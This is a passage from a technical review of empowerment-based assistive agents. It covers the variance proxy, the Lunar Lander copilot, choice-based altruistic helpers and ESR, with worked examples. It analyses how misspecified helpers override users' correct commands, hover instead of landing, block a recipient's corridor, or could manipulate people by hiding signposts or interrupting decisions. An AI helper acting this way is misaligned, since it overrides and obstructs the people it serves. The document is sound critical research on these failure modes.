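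One problem is that variance measures the spread of the end states rather than their number. Suppose a person is in a corridor of eleven cells, numbered from −5 to 5. If they can end up in any cell, and random actions lead to each equally often, the variance is 10 and the person has $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits of empowerment. A helper that maximises variance would install a moving walkway that always carries the person to one end or the other, whichever they choose, because this raises the variance to 25, even though it leaves them with only 1 bit.

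The published pseudocode has another quirk. It flattens the list of final states before taking the variance, so the horizontal and vertical coordinates go into the same list. Taken literally, with coordinates $x$ and $y$ whose means are $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2.$$

The last term depends only on where the end states are. If every rollout ended at $x = 0$, $y = 10$, someone with no influence would score 25. Computing the variance of each coordinate separately and adding them up would avoid this.

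### Noise mistaken for control

Variance, like entropic choice, also rises when outcomes become more random. For an action $A$ and an end position $S'$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(S') = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S' \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S' \mid A)\big].$$

The first term, $P$, is the spread that the actions cause. The second, $N$, is the noise that remains once the action is known. The proxy rewards $P + N$, but the person's control depends on how large $P$ is compared with $N$.

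In an example constructed for this reference, a person can push a cart left or right and does each half the time. On firm ground, a push moves the cart 1 metre, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres shifts the end point. On an icy slope, a push moves it only 0.1 metres, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres.

| Place | Effect of a push | Standard deviation of the noise | Variance of the end point | Mutual information |
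|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | ±1 | 0.1 | $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$ | About 1 bit |
| Icy slope | ±0.1 | 2 | $0.01 + 4 = 4.01$ | About 0.002 bits |

On firm ground the two outcomes almost never overlap, so the end point shows which way the person pushed. The end point shows almost nothing about this on the slope, but a helper that maximises variance would take the person there because the variance is four times as high.

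The formula from the pendulum example shows the difference. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, empowerment in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + P/N)$. Salge and colleagues point out that this becomes infinite as the noise vanishes, because only noise makes different outcomes overlap. Converting a variance into bits therefore requires knowing how much of it is noise.

If $N$ is the same in every state, $P + N$ and $P/N$ rise together, and in one dimension the proxy ranks states correctly. Du and colleagues explicitly assume that the noise is homogeneous in this sense and that the signal is strong compared with it.

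With more than one dimension, the proxy can rank places differently from mutual information even when the noise is homogeneous. Suppose noise has a variance of 1 in each of two directions. In one place, the person's random actions add a variance of 5 in both directions. In another, they add 12 in one direction and nothing in the other. The total variance is 12 in the first place and 14 in the second, so the proxy ranks the second higher. But if the noise and the effects of the actions are Gaussian, the mutual information is 2.58 bits in the first place and only 1.85 in the second.

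Some current methods handle this better. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes a calculation that uses the determinant of the end states' covariance matrix, which measures the volume of their spread. In the example, the determinant is $6 \times 6 = 36$ in the first place and $13 \times 1 = 13$ in the second, which ranks them correctly. The matrix contains a separate term for noise, but the formula doesn't subtract the entropy of that noise. This doesn't affect the ranking if the noise is the same in every state, but if it varies, the formula could still score the icy slope higher.

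To do better, the helper has to find out how much of the spread comes from actions. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) applies the pendulum formula to several directions at once and allocates none of the fixed total power to directions where actions have too little effect. On the icy slope, where a push is tiny compared with the noise, this calculation would give a score close to zero.

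A light dial illustrates the error. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes one that sets a random brightness at every turn, like a wheel of fortune. It produces more outcomes than a plain switch but is less empowering, because the person can't predict what a turn will do. Suppose it has ten levels, evenly spaced from dark to full brightness. Counting end states gives the dial $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits and the switch 1 bit, even though the person can't choose the dial's level. Variance ranks them correctly, at 0.10 for the dial and 0.25 for the switch, but only because the switch's two levels are as far apart as possible.

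A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues raised a more serious case, asking what a wheelchair would do if it used the proxy to try to empower its occupant. Someone who uses a pedestrian crossing almost certainly reaches the other side, while jaywalking has many possible outcomes. If those outcomes are more spread out, jaywalking scores higher on the proxy, and the extra spread comes from the traffic.

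Traffic that never touches the person can still distort the score. If the final states include the positions of passing cars, the cars' movements raise the variance. True empowerment stays the same however such features change because, as *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) explains, features that actions can't affect make no difference to which actions are the most distinguishable.

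Du and colleagues defend the proxy by explaining that their helper had to learn while people were playing, so they put computational efficiency ahead of numerical accuracy. They add that the coarse estimate was good enough to raise players' success. A summary of the reviews lists the noise assumption among the paper's clear limitations, though the reviewers agreed to accept the paper.

*Assistance via Empowerment* uses this estimate because it needs a fast one, but the estimate still isn't safe where noise varies. Running each random action sequence twice might help. Half the average squared difference between the paired end points would estimate $N$, which the helper could subtract from the variance. On the icy slope, this would reduce the expected score from 4.01 to 0.01. The correction doubles the number of rollouts and works only if the simulator reproduces the real noise.

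### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

Du and colleagues used the game Lunar Lander for their tests with people. The player steers a spacecraft with a main engine and two side thrusters, and has to land it between two flags, which are in a different place each time. The game is hard because the lander moves fast and the controls are limited.

The helper is a copilot that shares the controls, a design from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The copilot learns to estimate the value of each of the six possible commands, meaning the reward that will follow. It subtracts the worst command's value from all six and accepts the player's command if the result is at least $1 - \alpha$ times the best command's, where $\alpha$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Otherwise it executes the acceptable command most similar to the player's. If $\alpha = 0.6$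 and the best command is worth 10 points more than the worst, the copilot accepts any command worth at least 4 points more than the worst.

Du and colleagues added the empowerment bonus to the reward from which the copilot learns these values. An error in the bonus can therefore make the copilot override a player's correct command.

At each state, the program runs ten rollouts of random commands and takes the variance of the lander's final positions. With only ten samples, a single estimate is rough. If the positions follow a bell curve in one dimension, its standard error is $\sqrt{2/9}$, or about 47%, of the true variance. The copilot visits many similar states during training, which averages out much of this error.

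Running more rollouts would still leave a systematic error in the estimate. The random commands go straight to the thrusters, whereas in the real game the player needs time to react and the copilot may replace the player's command. The estimate depends only on the lander's state, so it measures how widely the lander itself can move, regardless of the player's reaction time or how often the copilot overrides commands. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the player's empowerment and the copilot's are coupled, because both control the same lander.

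### Simulated pilots

Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tested the copilots with the kinds of simulated pilots Reddy and colleagues had designed. They first trained a pilot that was given the landing site's location. Without a copilot, it landed successfully in 58.2% of games. They then impaired it in various ways. The laggy pilot repeats its previous command 85% of the time. The noisy pilot gives a wrong command 30% of the time. The sensor pilot steers left or right towards the site but never fires the main engine, and a fourth pilot does nothing.

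| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The percentages are successful landings, averaged over ten training runs. The bonus helped every pilot except the laggy one, for which the two copilots differ by only 1.1 percentage points. The bonus may have had little to add there because a laggy pilot is easy to help. Reddy and colleagues found that a copilot trained with no pilot landed 29% of games with their laggy pilot, compared with 31% for one trained with that pilot.

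The sensor pilot is the clearest case of a wrong model. The rollouts fire the main engine at random, but this pilot never fires it, so the estimate includes control that the pilot doesn't use. The bonus still almost quadrupled its landing rate, though the rate remained low. A steadier lander is probably easier for any of these pilots to land, so the copilot's preference for steady flight would be right despite the error.

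The comparison favours the bonus in two ways. Each percentage comes from the best copilot for that pilot, and Du and colleagues tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 before settling on 0.001, while the copilot without the bonus had no such weight to tune. That copilot also did unusually badly with the noisy pilot, which landed more often alone than with its help. In the experiments of Reddy and colleagues, a copilot without an empowerment bonus raised their noisy pilot's success from 15% to 24%. The pilots and training differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the 22-point gain in the table may come from a weak baseline.

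### The study with human players

Du and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each played 25 practice games, then 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The researchers balanced the order of the copilots so that practice wouldn't favour either one. They first trained both copilots with the simulated laggy pilot, then continued training them on each person's games.

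Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the copilot that lacked the bonus and in 33% with the one that had it. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 percentage points, and a paired test gave $p < 0.0001$. This is good evidence that the bonus helped in this game. Nobody played the scored games without a copilot, so the study doesn't show how much either copilot improved on unaided play. A reviewer of Du and colleagues also doubted whether the copilots could learn much from a person in 50 games after so much training with a simulated pilot. If they didn't, they had learned how to help mainly from that laggy simulated pilot.

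The survey used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | With the bonus | Without the bonus | Corrected $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |

The correction accounts for the number of questions, because when there are several, one may look significant by chance. After the correction, only the first difference remains significant. When Du and colleagues asked players directly whether they preferred the copilot with the bonus, the most common answer was 7, but the mean was 4.9 with a standard deviation of 2, so opinions varied widely.

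The method is meant to increase people's control, but the result on control is less convincing than the result on landings. Even with the bonus, players on average leaned slightly towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful commands. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied and slowed the lander but left them with less control over the left and right thrusters. Most could manage with this, and the slower flight gave them more time to steer towards the flags.

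The rollouts can't measure this loss of control because they don't include the copilot. Players made a similar complaint in an earlier study by Reddy and colleagues, which had no empowerment bonus and used a reward that penalised speed and tilt directly. They found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes but too aggressive in stabilising the flight, which slowed the descent.

### When the copilot will not land

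Du and colleagues found that the weight on the bonus has to be small. When it is too large, the copilot overrides the player and hovers, because the bonus for staying in the air outweighs the reward for landing. A reviewer of the paper had noticed this incentive in the formula. As the lander nears its goal, more rollouts end there, so the variance, and with it the bonus, falls when the player is about to succeed.

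As an invented example, suppose landing now earns 100 points, each step in the air earns a bonus of $c_{\text{emp}} V$, where $V$ is the variance, and the copilot discounts future reward by 1% per step. Hovering forever is then worth $c_{\text{emp}} V / 0.01$. If $V = 1$, hovering is worth more than landing once $c_{\text{emp}}$ exceeds 1. The game's time limit and its penalty for running out of time lower the value of hovering, so the actual threshold would be higher.

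The threshold also depends on the unit of length. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every variance by 10,000, so a weight that worked before could keep the lander in the air. Mutual information doesn't change with the unit, so a weight on true empowerment wouldn't have this problem.

True empowerment would still favour hovering, though. It is positive in the air but zero on the ground, where the game is over and the player can no longer change the outcome. If the weight on empowerment were large enough, a copilot with a perfect model and an exact calculation would have the same reason to refuse to land, so the failure comes from the objective.

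The landing reward keeps the copilot from hovering, but it also brings the player's goal back into the method. The copilot can't see the flags, but it earns reward for landing between them and has a record of the player's last 20 commands. It can therefore learn to infer from those commands where the player is heading, and Du and colleagues say it will implicitly try to do so. The helper in the grid had no such reward and no information about the goal. In the game, the people who landed twice as often had help from a copilot trained to reach their goal as well as to increase their control.

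## Altruistic reinforcement learning: estimates from watching another agent move

The copilot in Lunar Lander estimated the player's influence from random commands, which no player would give. Franzmeyer and colleagues (ICLR 2022) base the estimate on how the recipient actually moves. Their helper is rewarded for the recipient's choice, meaning the variety of states the recipient reaches under its own policy. Unlike the copilot, it gets no reward for completing the recipient's task.

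They prefer choice to empowerment partly because the helper can estimate choice without a simulator. They also argue that an agent that can reach many states can probably reach the one it wants, so giving it more choice should help with most goals it might have.

### From observed moves to a score

In the grid experiments, the helper keeps a record of where the recipient goes from each cell. If it has seen the recipient in cell $i$ on $N_i$ occasions, and the next step led to cell $j$ on $N_{ij}$ of them, it estimates the probability of that step as

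$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}.$$

These estimates form a transition matrix $\hat{P}$, with one row for each starting cell. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and $\hat{P}^n$ gives those for $n$ steps. Discrete choice is the number of entries above zero in the row of $\hat{P}^n$ for the recipient's current cell, and entropic choice is the entropy of that row.

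An example invented for this reference, with three rooms in a line, illustrates the calculation. The recipient starts in the hall. From there, it stays half the time and moves to the kitchen half the time. From the kitchen, it returns to the hall half the time and otherwise goes into the garden. After one step, it is equally likely to be in the hall or the kitchen, so its entropic choice is 1 bit. After two steps, the probabilities are 0.5 for the hall and 0.25 each for the kitchen and the garden, so its entropic choice is 1.5 bits.

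If the door is shut and the recipient stays in the kitchen whenever it would have gone through, the one-step and two-step scores are both 1 bit. Opening the door therefore adds half a bit to the two-step score and nothing to the one-step score.

Calculating immediate choice requires only the probability of each action the recipient might take next, not the matrix. This takes much less computation, but the score can't account for a door that is two steps away.

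To keep the helper's own movements out of the score, Franzmeyer and colleagues measure entropic choice as

$$H(S_{t+n} \mid A_{\text{helper}}, s_t) = H(S_{t+n}, A_{\text{helper}} \mid s_t) - H(A_{\text{helper}} \mid s_t),$$

where $A_{\text{helper}}$ is the helper's sequence of actions over the same $n$ steps. Suppose the recipient is stuck in one cell while the helper steps at random into one of four others. The combined state has an entropy of 2 bits, but all of it comes from the helper's actions. Subtracting their 2 bits leaves 0, the right score for a recipient that can't move.

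To calculate the matrix, the helper assumes it will stay where it is for all $n$ steps. Its own actions then have no entropy to subtract, and it doesn't have to predict a policy it is still learning.

The helper maximises the sum of all future scores, with less weight on later ones, so how far ahead it looks depends on the discount factor as well as the horizon $n$. A score five steps from now has a weight of about 0.17 with a discount factor of 0.7, but only 0.00001 with a factor of 0.1.

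### A door and a dead end

In one grid, the recipient can't reach its goal while a door is shut, and only the helper can operate the door's switch. In the other grid, the recipient's goal is at the end of a narrow corridor. The recipient can reach it without help, but the helper can block the entrance by standing in it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, and found that these settings affected whether the helper opened the door and whether it blocked the corridor. They report that a large enough horizon and discount factor prevent the blocking.

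A constructed layout shows why a helper meant to increase choice would shut the recipient out. A three-cell corridor leads off the middle of one side of a five-by-five-cell room. The recipient's goal is at the far end of the corridor, and the recipient mostly stays there once it arrives. It occasionally makes each of the other possible moves, so discrete choice counts every cell within reach. The helper stands outside these 28 cells unless it is blocking the corridor.

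| Horizon (steps) | Recipient at its goal, corridor open (cells) | Recipient in the room, waiting at the blocked entrance (cells) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 7 | 22 | 25 |
| 8 | 26 | 25 |
| 12 | 28 | 25 |

With a horizon of three steps, the recipient has much less choice at its goal than in the room, so the helper scores higher by keeping it away. With a horizon of eight or more steps, the recipient can get back out of the corridor and across most of the room, so blocking it lowers the score.

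The discount factor matters because the recipient needs time to walk down the corridor. A helper with a discount factor of 0.1 gives almost no weight to the low score at the end, so it has little reason to stand in the entrance. A helper with a discount factor of 0.7 gives that score more weight, which makes a short horizon more dangerous.

The transition matrix in this example is exact, so better observation would not stop the helper from blocking the corridor. The argument that choice serves most goals does not apply to this recipient, because the only cell it wants is in the blocked corridor. The corridor contains only 3 of the 28 cells, so a recipient with a random goal would usually lose nothing.

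Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method at different horizons. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 steps but left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. With a horizon of 1, opening a door changes the estimate only if the recipient is already standing beside it.

A designer can find the right horizon by trying several in a small grid where the goal is known. In a building, though, corridors differ in length and the helper doesn't know which ones matter. A horizon long enough for one corridor can be too short for the next, but errors in the dynamics model add up as the horizon grows, as the earlier calculations showed.

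### Foraging and tag

The other two environments are harder. In the foraging game, the recipient can pick an apple only if the helper is also standing next to it. In tag, pursuers chase the recipient and the helpers try to protect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that, across their environments, the helpers performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

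These results support choice as an objective, but not estimating it from observed moves. In foraging and tag, the helper's reward came directly from the recipient's policy or from the neural networks that produce it, so the helper had exact action probabilities for every situation, including rare ones. A helper watching a person sees only the actions the person takes.

Tag also suits immediate choice unusually well. When a pursuer is close, there may be only one safe direction, and a competent recipient takes it nearly every time, so its next action has low entropy. When the helper keeps the pursuers away, several directions are about equally good, and the entropy rises. Low entropy usually means danger in this game, so a helper that raises it will tend to protect the recipient.

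### Moves the helper never saw

In the grid experiments, the helper treats any step it has never observed as impossible, because the count for that step is zero. Suppose a person goes from the kitchen into the garden on 2% of their kitchen visits. After 50 visits, there is a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) that the helper has not seen this happen. If the garden is the only way to ten other places, the estimate then leaves out all of them, since every path to them includes a step with an estimated probability of zero, and the helper would calculate no loss to the person from blocking the garden door.

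This is the opposite of the mistake in the earlier wheelchair example. The observing helper would soon see that the wheelchair never went onto the raised floor, and would correctly leave the raised floor out of its estimate of where the person could go. But it would also leave out a room that the person could enter but hadn't visited yet.

Locked doors cause a related problem. If the garden door was locked the whole time the helper was watching, the helper never saw the recipient walk through it and has no evidence that unlocking it would help. During training in a grid, the helper sometimes operates the switch by chance and can then see the recipient walk through. In a real house, the person may have stopped trying the handle long ago, in which case unlocking the door once wouldn't be enough to provide that evidence.

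Adding a small number to every count, a common statistical remedy for zero counts, works badly here. In a grid of 100 cells, if we add one count for every possible next cell to 50 real observations, two thirds of the estimated probability comes from the added counts. Most of it goes to jumps across the grid that nobody could make. Discrete choice would also become useless, because every cell would appear reachable from every other in a single step. Adding counts only for neighbouring cells avoids this, but then the designer has to specify which cells a person could move between, and the helper can again be wrong about what that person's body can do.

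### Help that takes several moves

An estimate that assumes the helper stands still can miss help that requires it to move. In another example made for this reference, three rooms are in a row, with a door between each room and the next. Each door stays open only while the helper stands on its switch. The recipient starts in the first room and could reach all three if the helper held the first door open, then walked over to hold the second.

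The helper never finds this through its calculation. With the helper on the first switch, the recipient can reach the first and second rooms, so its discrete choice is 2. Once the recipient is in the second room, it can reach the first and second rooms if the helper stays on the first switch, or the second and third if the helper moves to the second switch. Both options score 2, so the helper has no reason to walk to the second switch, and the recipient may never reach the third room.

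Some help in stages avoids this problem. If the doors stayed open after a single press, the helper could learn to press both switches, because a state with both doors open has a higher score and reinforcement learning takes later scores into account. Whether the higher score justifies the walk then depends on the discount factor. The assumption causes more problems when the helper has to be in different places at different times.

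The calculation can also count harmless movement as obstruction. A helper passing through a doorway occupies it for one step, but the calculation treats the doorway as blocked for the whole horizon. With a horizon of 12 steps, the helper might take a long detour to avoid blocking the doorway for one step.

### Determination mistaken for lack of choice

A helper that measures choice treats the recipient's policy as a measure of what the recipient can do. What a recipient does and what it can do differ most when it knows what it wants.

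As an example made for this reference, take an agent that is free to move in four directions, each leading to a different cell. It wants to go north, and does so with probability 0.97. It takes each of the other directions with probability 0.01. Its immediate choice is

$$-0.97\log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01\log_2 0.01 = 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

A lost agent in the same place, with the same four directions open, picks one at random and scores 2 bits on immediate choice. Empowerment is 2 bits for both agents, but effective empowerment here gives each agent the same score as immediate choice.

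The helper would calculate a discrete choice of 4 for both agents if it knew their exact policies. But if it relied on 100 observed moves, it would have a 37% chance of missing any given direction that the determined agent takes 1% of the time. On average it would count about 2.9 directions for the determined agent, so it would still tend to estimate that this agent had less choice than the other.

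The score can also rise as the recipient gets further from its goal. Suppose the goal lies due north in an open grid and is worth 1, discounted by 10% for each step it takes to get there. From $d$ cells away, the whole journey takes $d$ steps if the first step is north and $d + 2$ if it is in any other direction. The Boltzmann policy, a common model of imperfect decisions, makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\tau$ sets how often the agent picks a worse one. With $\tau = 0.05$, immediate choice has the following values.

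| Distance to the goal (cells) | Probability of stepping north | Immediate choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 1.97 |

The agent is less careful far from the goal, where one wrong step matters little, than next to it, where the right step is obvious. All four moves are possible in every row, yet a helper that maximises immediate choice would prefer the recipient to be 20 cells from the goal.

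The behavior such a helper encourages depends on what it can change. In the experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the recipient first and then kept its policy fixed, so the helper could only steer it into situations where that policy was less certain. A helper that works with people can also affect how they decide. It could raise its score by hiding a signpost, adding attractive but irrelevant options, or interrupting someone who had just made up their mind. It might also leave a confused person alone, because their wandering already looks like having many choices.

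*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a simulated agent that frees its pet for a similar reason. The agent seeks variety in its own actions and in the state of its surroundings, which includes the pet's position. It can open or close a fence by pressing a lever. When the agent weighted both kinds of variety equally, it left the fence open nearly all the time, and the pet could roam. When it gave the state no weight, the fence was open about half the time. The paper calls leaving the fence open more "altruistic" because the agent gives up some of its own variety of action. But the agent gains from the open fence only because the pet wanders. If the pet always lay down in the same spot, opening the fence would add no variety, even if the pet would have liked to be able to leave.

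The mistake comes from looking at the recipient's behaviour under one goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss two measures that compare its behaviour across several possible goals. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the recipient's goal and the path it takes. Individual power, which Heitzig and Potham proposed, is $\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$, where $C_g$ is the probability that the recipient would attain candidate goal $g$ if it pursued that goal, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable success.

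Suppose each of the four neighbouring cells is equally likely to be the goal. The determined agent steps into the goal with probability 0.97, whichever cell it is, while the lost agent still moves at random. With $\zeta = 2$, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Determined agent | Lost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 2 | 2 |
| Immediate choice, with the goal fixed (bits) | 0.24 | 2 |
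| Goal revelation (bits) | 1.76 | 0 |
| Individual power | 1.91 | −2 |

Both new measures rank the determined agent higher, but goal revelation has its own flaw in that it doesn't measure whether the agent can reach its goals. If someone rewired the controls so that every command took the agent to the wrong cell, an observer could still work out the goal from the path. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such a relabelling leaves goal revelation unchanged. Individual power would fall to −11.3 here, because the agent would reach each goal only 1% of the time.

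These differences also arise outside contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal revelation and individual power in simulations of random one-step environments. Even though they excluded rewired controls and influence over irrelevant things, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

To calculate individual power, a helper needs a list of candidate goals and a model of what the recipient would do to pursue each one. Watching someone walk north every day shows how they pursue one goal, but not whether they could reach the southern exit if they wanted to.

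## Learned estimates of a person's influence, and what the data leave out

Counting where a recipient goes works in a grid with a few dozen cells, but in a kitchen full of pans and ingredients almost no situation occurs twice. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which replaces the counts with neural networks that can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. The helper records its own moves as well as the person's, so the method doesn't have to assume that the helper will stand still.

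### Two predictors and one reward

ESR trains two predictors on the same record of past interaction. The first receives the current state, the helper's action and the person's action. The second receives the same inputs except the person's action. Each can score any later state, and the score is high if that state is more likely to follow from the inputs than it is on average. The helper's reward is the first predictor's score for a later state that actually occurred, minus the second predictor's score for that state.

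To train the predictors, the program draws a batch of moments from the record, along with a state that followed each one after a random number of steps. The networks then learn to match each moment to its own later state and not to the others in the batch. With enough data and training, the scores become

$$\phi(s,a_r,a_h)^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_h,a_r)}{C_1 P(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a_r)^\top\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_r)}{C_2 P(g)},$$

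where $g$ is the later state, $P(g)$ is how common it is in the whole record, $\phi$, $\phi'$ and $\psi$ are lists of numbers that the networks produce, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Subtracting one score from the other removes $P(g)$. The average of what remains is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state, plus a constant.

Suppose a person in a hall turns left or right equally often. After a left turn they are later in the kitchen with probability 0.9 and in the study with probability 0.1, and after a right turn these probabilities are reversed. Each room makes up 20% of the record. When the person turns left and ends up in the kitchen, the first score is $\log_2(0.9/0.2) = 2.17$ and the second is $\log_2(0.5/0.2) = 1.32$, so the reward is 0.85. If they end up in the study instead, the reward is −2.32. The average reward is 0.53 bits. If crates block both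 passages, the person stays in the hall whichever way they turn, so the two scores are equal and the reward is zero.

If crates block only the left passage, a person who turns left stays in the hall and one who turns right reaches the study. One step later, the person's position still shows which way they turned, so the mutual information for that step is as high as with both passages open. Clearing the left passage increases the helper's reward only through the choices the person can make once in the kitchen. ESR can take those later choices into account because the helper maximises the sum of present and future rewards. When Myers and colleagues trained a helper to maximise only the immediate reward, it did far worse.

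They also tried leaving the helper's action out of both predictors. This made learning harder, especially in grids with many blocks, and they suggest that knowing the helper's action removes noise from the estimate.

The paper treats the unknown constant as harmless because it adds the same amount to every step. This is true if the interaction never ends. If it ends when the person reaches a goal, a constant of 0.1 per step gives the helper an extra 2 in total reward, before discounting, for delaying the person by 20 steps. The copilot in Lunar Lander had a similar incentive to stay in the air.

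### The dynamics model inside the scores

The ESR helper doesn't simulate the person or predict the next state. Like a helper that counts moves, it can learn from the record how wide the person is and which floors a wheelchair can cross, so nobody has to specify either.

The scores do contain a dynamics model, though. Rearranging the first formula gives

$$P(g \mid s, a_h, a_r) = C_1\, P(g)\, e^{\phi(s,a_r,a_h)^\top\psi(g)},$$

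which is the probability of each later state after the person's action and the helper's. In the hall example, multiplying the kitchen's share of the record, 0.2, by the ratio 4.5 recovers the probability of 0.9. Errors in these probabilities can therefore mislead the helper in the same way as errors in a model that a designer wrote down.

This model takes the two current actions as inputs, but the later state also depends on how the person and the helper behave afterwards, and the model learns about that only from recorded behaviour. Suppose the helper used to hold a door open 20% of the time when the person approached, and now always does. If three quarters of the records are from before the change, the model will estimate that the person gets through 40% of the time. ESR reduces this error by collecting new experience throughout training, whereas the error would persist with a fixed set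 of old recordings.

### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, averaging the results over 20 training runs. With two blocks, ESR and Assistance via Empowerment ended up with similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, and Assistance via Empowerment did worse than a helper that acted at random. Helpers that inferred the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

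The helper did worse than random, which suggests that it was getting in the way. If its estimates had been pure noise, it should have done about as well as a random helper. Too few rollouts are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since ten blocks in a five-by-five grid leave the person at most 15 cells to reach. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because ESR and the older method differ both in the quantity they maximise and in how they estimate it.

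The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human, a policy that imitates recorded human play, cooked while the helper moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average rewards.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
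| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR beat the random helper by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in Coordination Ring and 32% in Cramped Room. The random helper is hard to beat in Cramped Room because the simulated cook evidently gets a lot done next to a partner that just moves around. Assistance via Empowerment reached only 7% of the random helper's score there. One plausible reason is that a helper standing in the wrong place in a small kitchen can stop the cook from working at all.

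In Coordination Ring, the ESR helper learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even when a different pot was nearly full. It did this because it increased the effect of the human's action, although finishing the fuller pot might have produced a meal sooner.

The helper trained by playing with the same kind of simulated human that it later assisted, so these scores are good evidence that ESR can learn to help a partner whose habits stay the same, but no evidence about a partner who starts doing something new.

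### From influence to reward

More influence is useful to a person only if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J, \qquad\text{or}\qquad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the effective empowerment summed over the interaction, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and $J$ is the average reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1. The person follows the Boltzmann policy, where $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better action. The theorem applies when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, which means the later states lie far in the future.

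The proof uses the fact that a person's actions depend on their goal and so carry information about it. If the person can gain only a little by choosing well, a Boltzmann policy is nearly random and its actions reveal little about the goal. So if the actions reveal a lot about the goal, the person must be able to gain more than a little by choosing well.

With $\beta = 10$, raising $\mathcal{E}$ from 0.5 to 2 nats raises the guaranteed minimum reward from 0.19 to 0.38. The option with more empowerment may still give less reward. For example, one option could have 2 nats and an actual reward of 0.4, while another has 0.5 nats and a reward of 0.9. Both satisfy the theorem, but the helper would pick the first because it has more empowerment.

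The first assumption is that the person's rewards are spread evenly over all states, so no state is more likely to matter than another. The board of seven toggles in the example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues breaks this assumption, because none of the candidate goals involves the toggles. The paper notes that other distributions of goals require a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To apply it, the helper would need to know something about what the person wants.

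The second assumption is that every state is reachable. As the paper writes it, some pair of policies must give every state a positive probability from the starting state. This condition isn't enough for the theorem to hold. If a person starts in a hall with two one-way doors, each leading to a room they can never leave, both rooms are reachable. With $\beta = 1$, the person takes the better door at most 73% of the time, so the choice of door carries at least 0.58 nats of information about which room they end up in. But $J$ can't exceed 1, so the theorem would limit $\mathcal{E}$ to $(1/e)^2 = 0.14$ nats.

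The proof relies on the stronger condition that where the person is in the distant future doesn't depend on what they do now. Under this condition the guarantee can become very weak. For example, suppose a person with $\beta = 1$ can step freely between two cells and moves almost at random. Only the next state depends on the current action, and the later state is the next one with probability $1-\gamma$. The summed effective empowerment is then about $(1-\gamma)/2$ nats. The guaranteed reward is 0.19 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and only 0.06 with $\gamma = 0.999$.

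The objective is also most likely to conflict with what a person wants when a choice is irreversible. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason.

### What the helper has to observe

The helper must know which action the person took, and the paper lists this as one of its main limitations. A camera records only movements, so the helper has to infer the action from them. Suppose a moving walkway carries someone left or right at random, and the helper infers the person's action from their direction of travel. The inferred action then always matches the outcome, and the helper estimates that the person has 1 bit of influence when they have none. The helper can also miss an action that is blocked, because pushing against a locked door can look like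 standing still.

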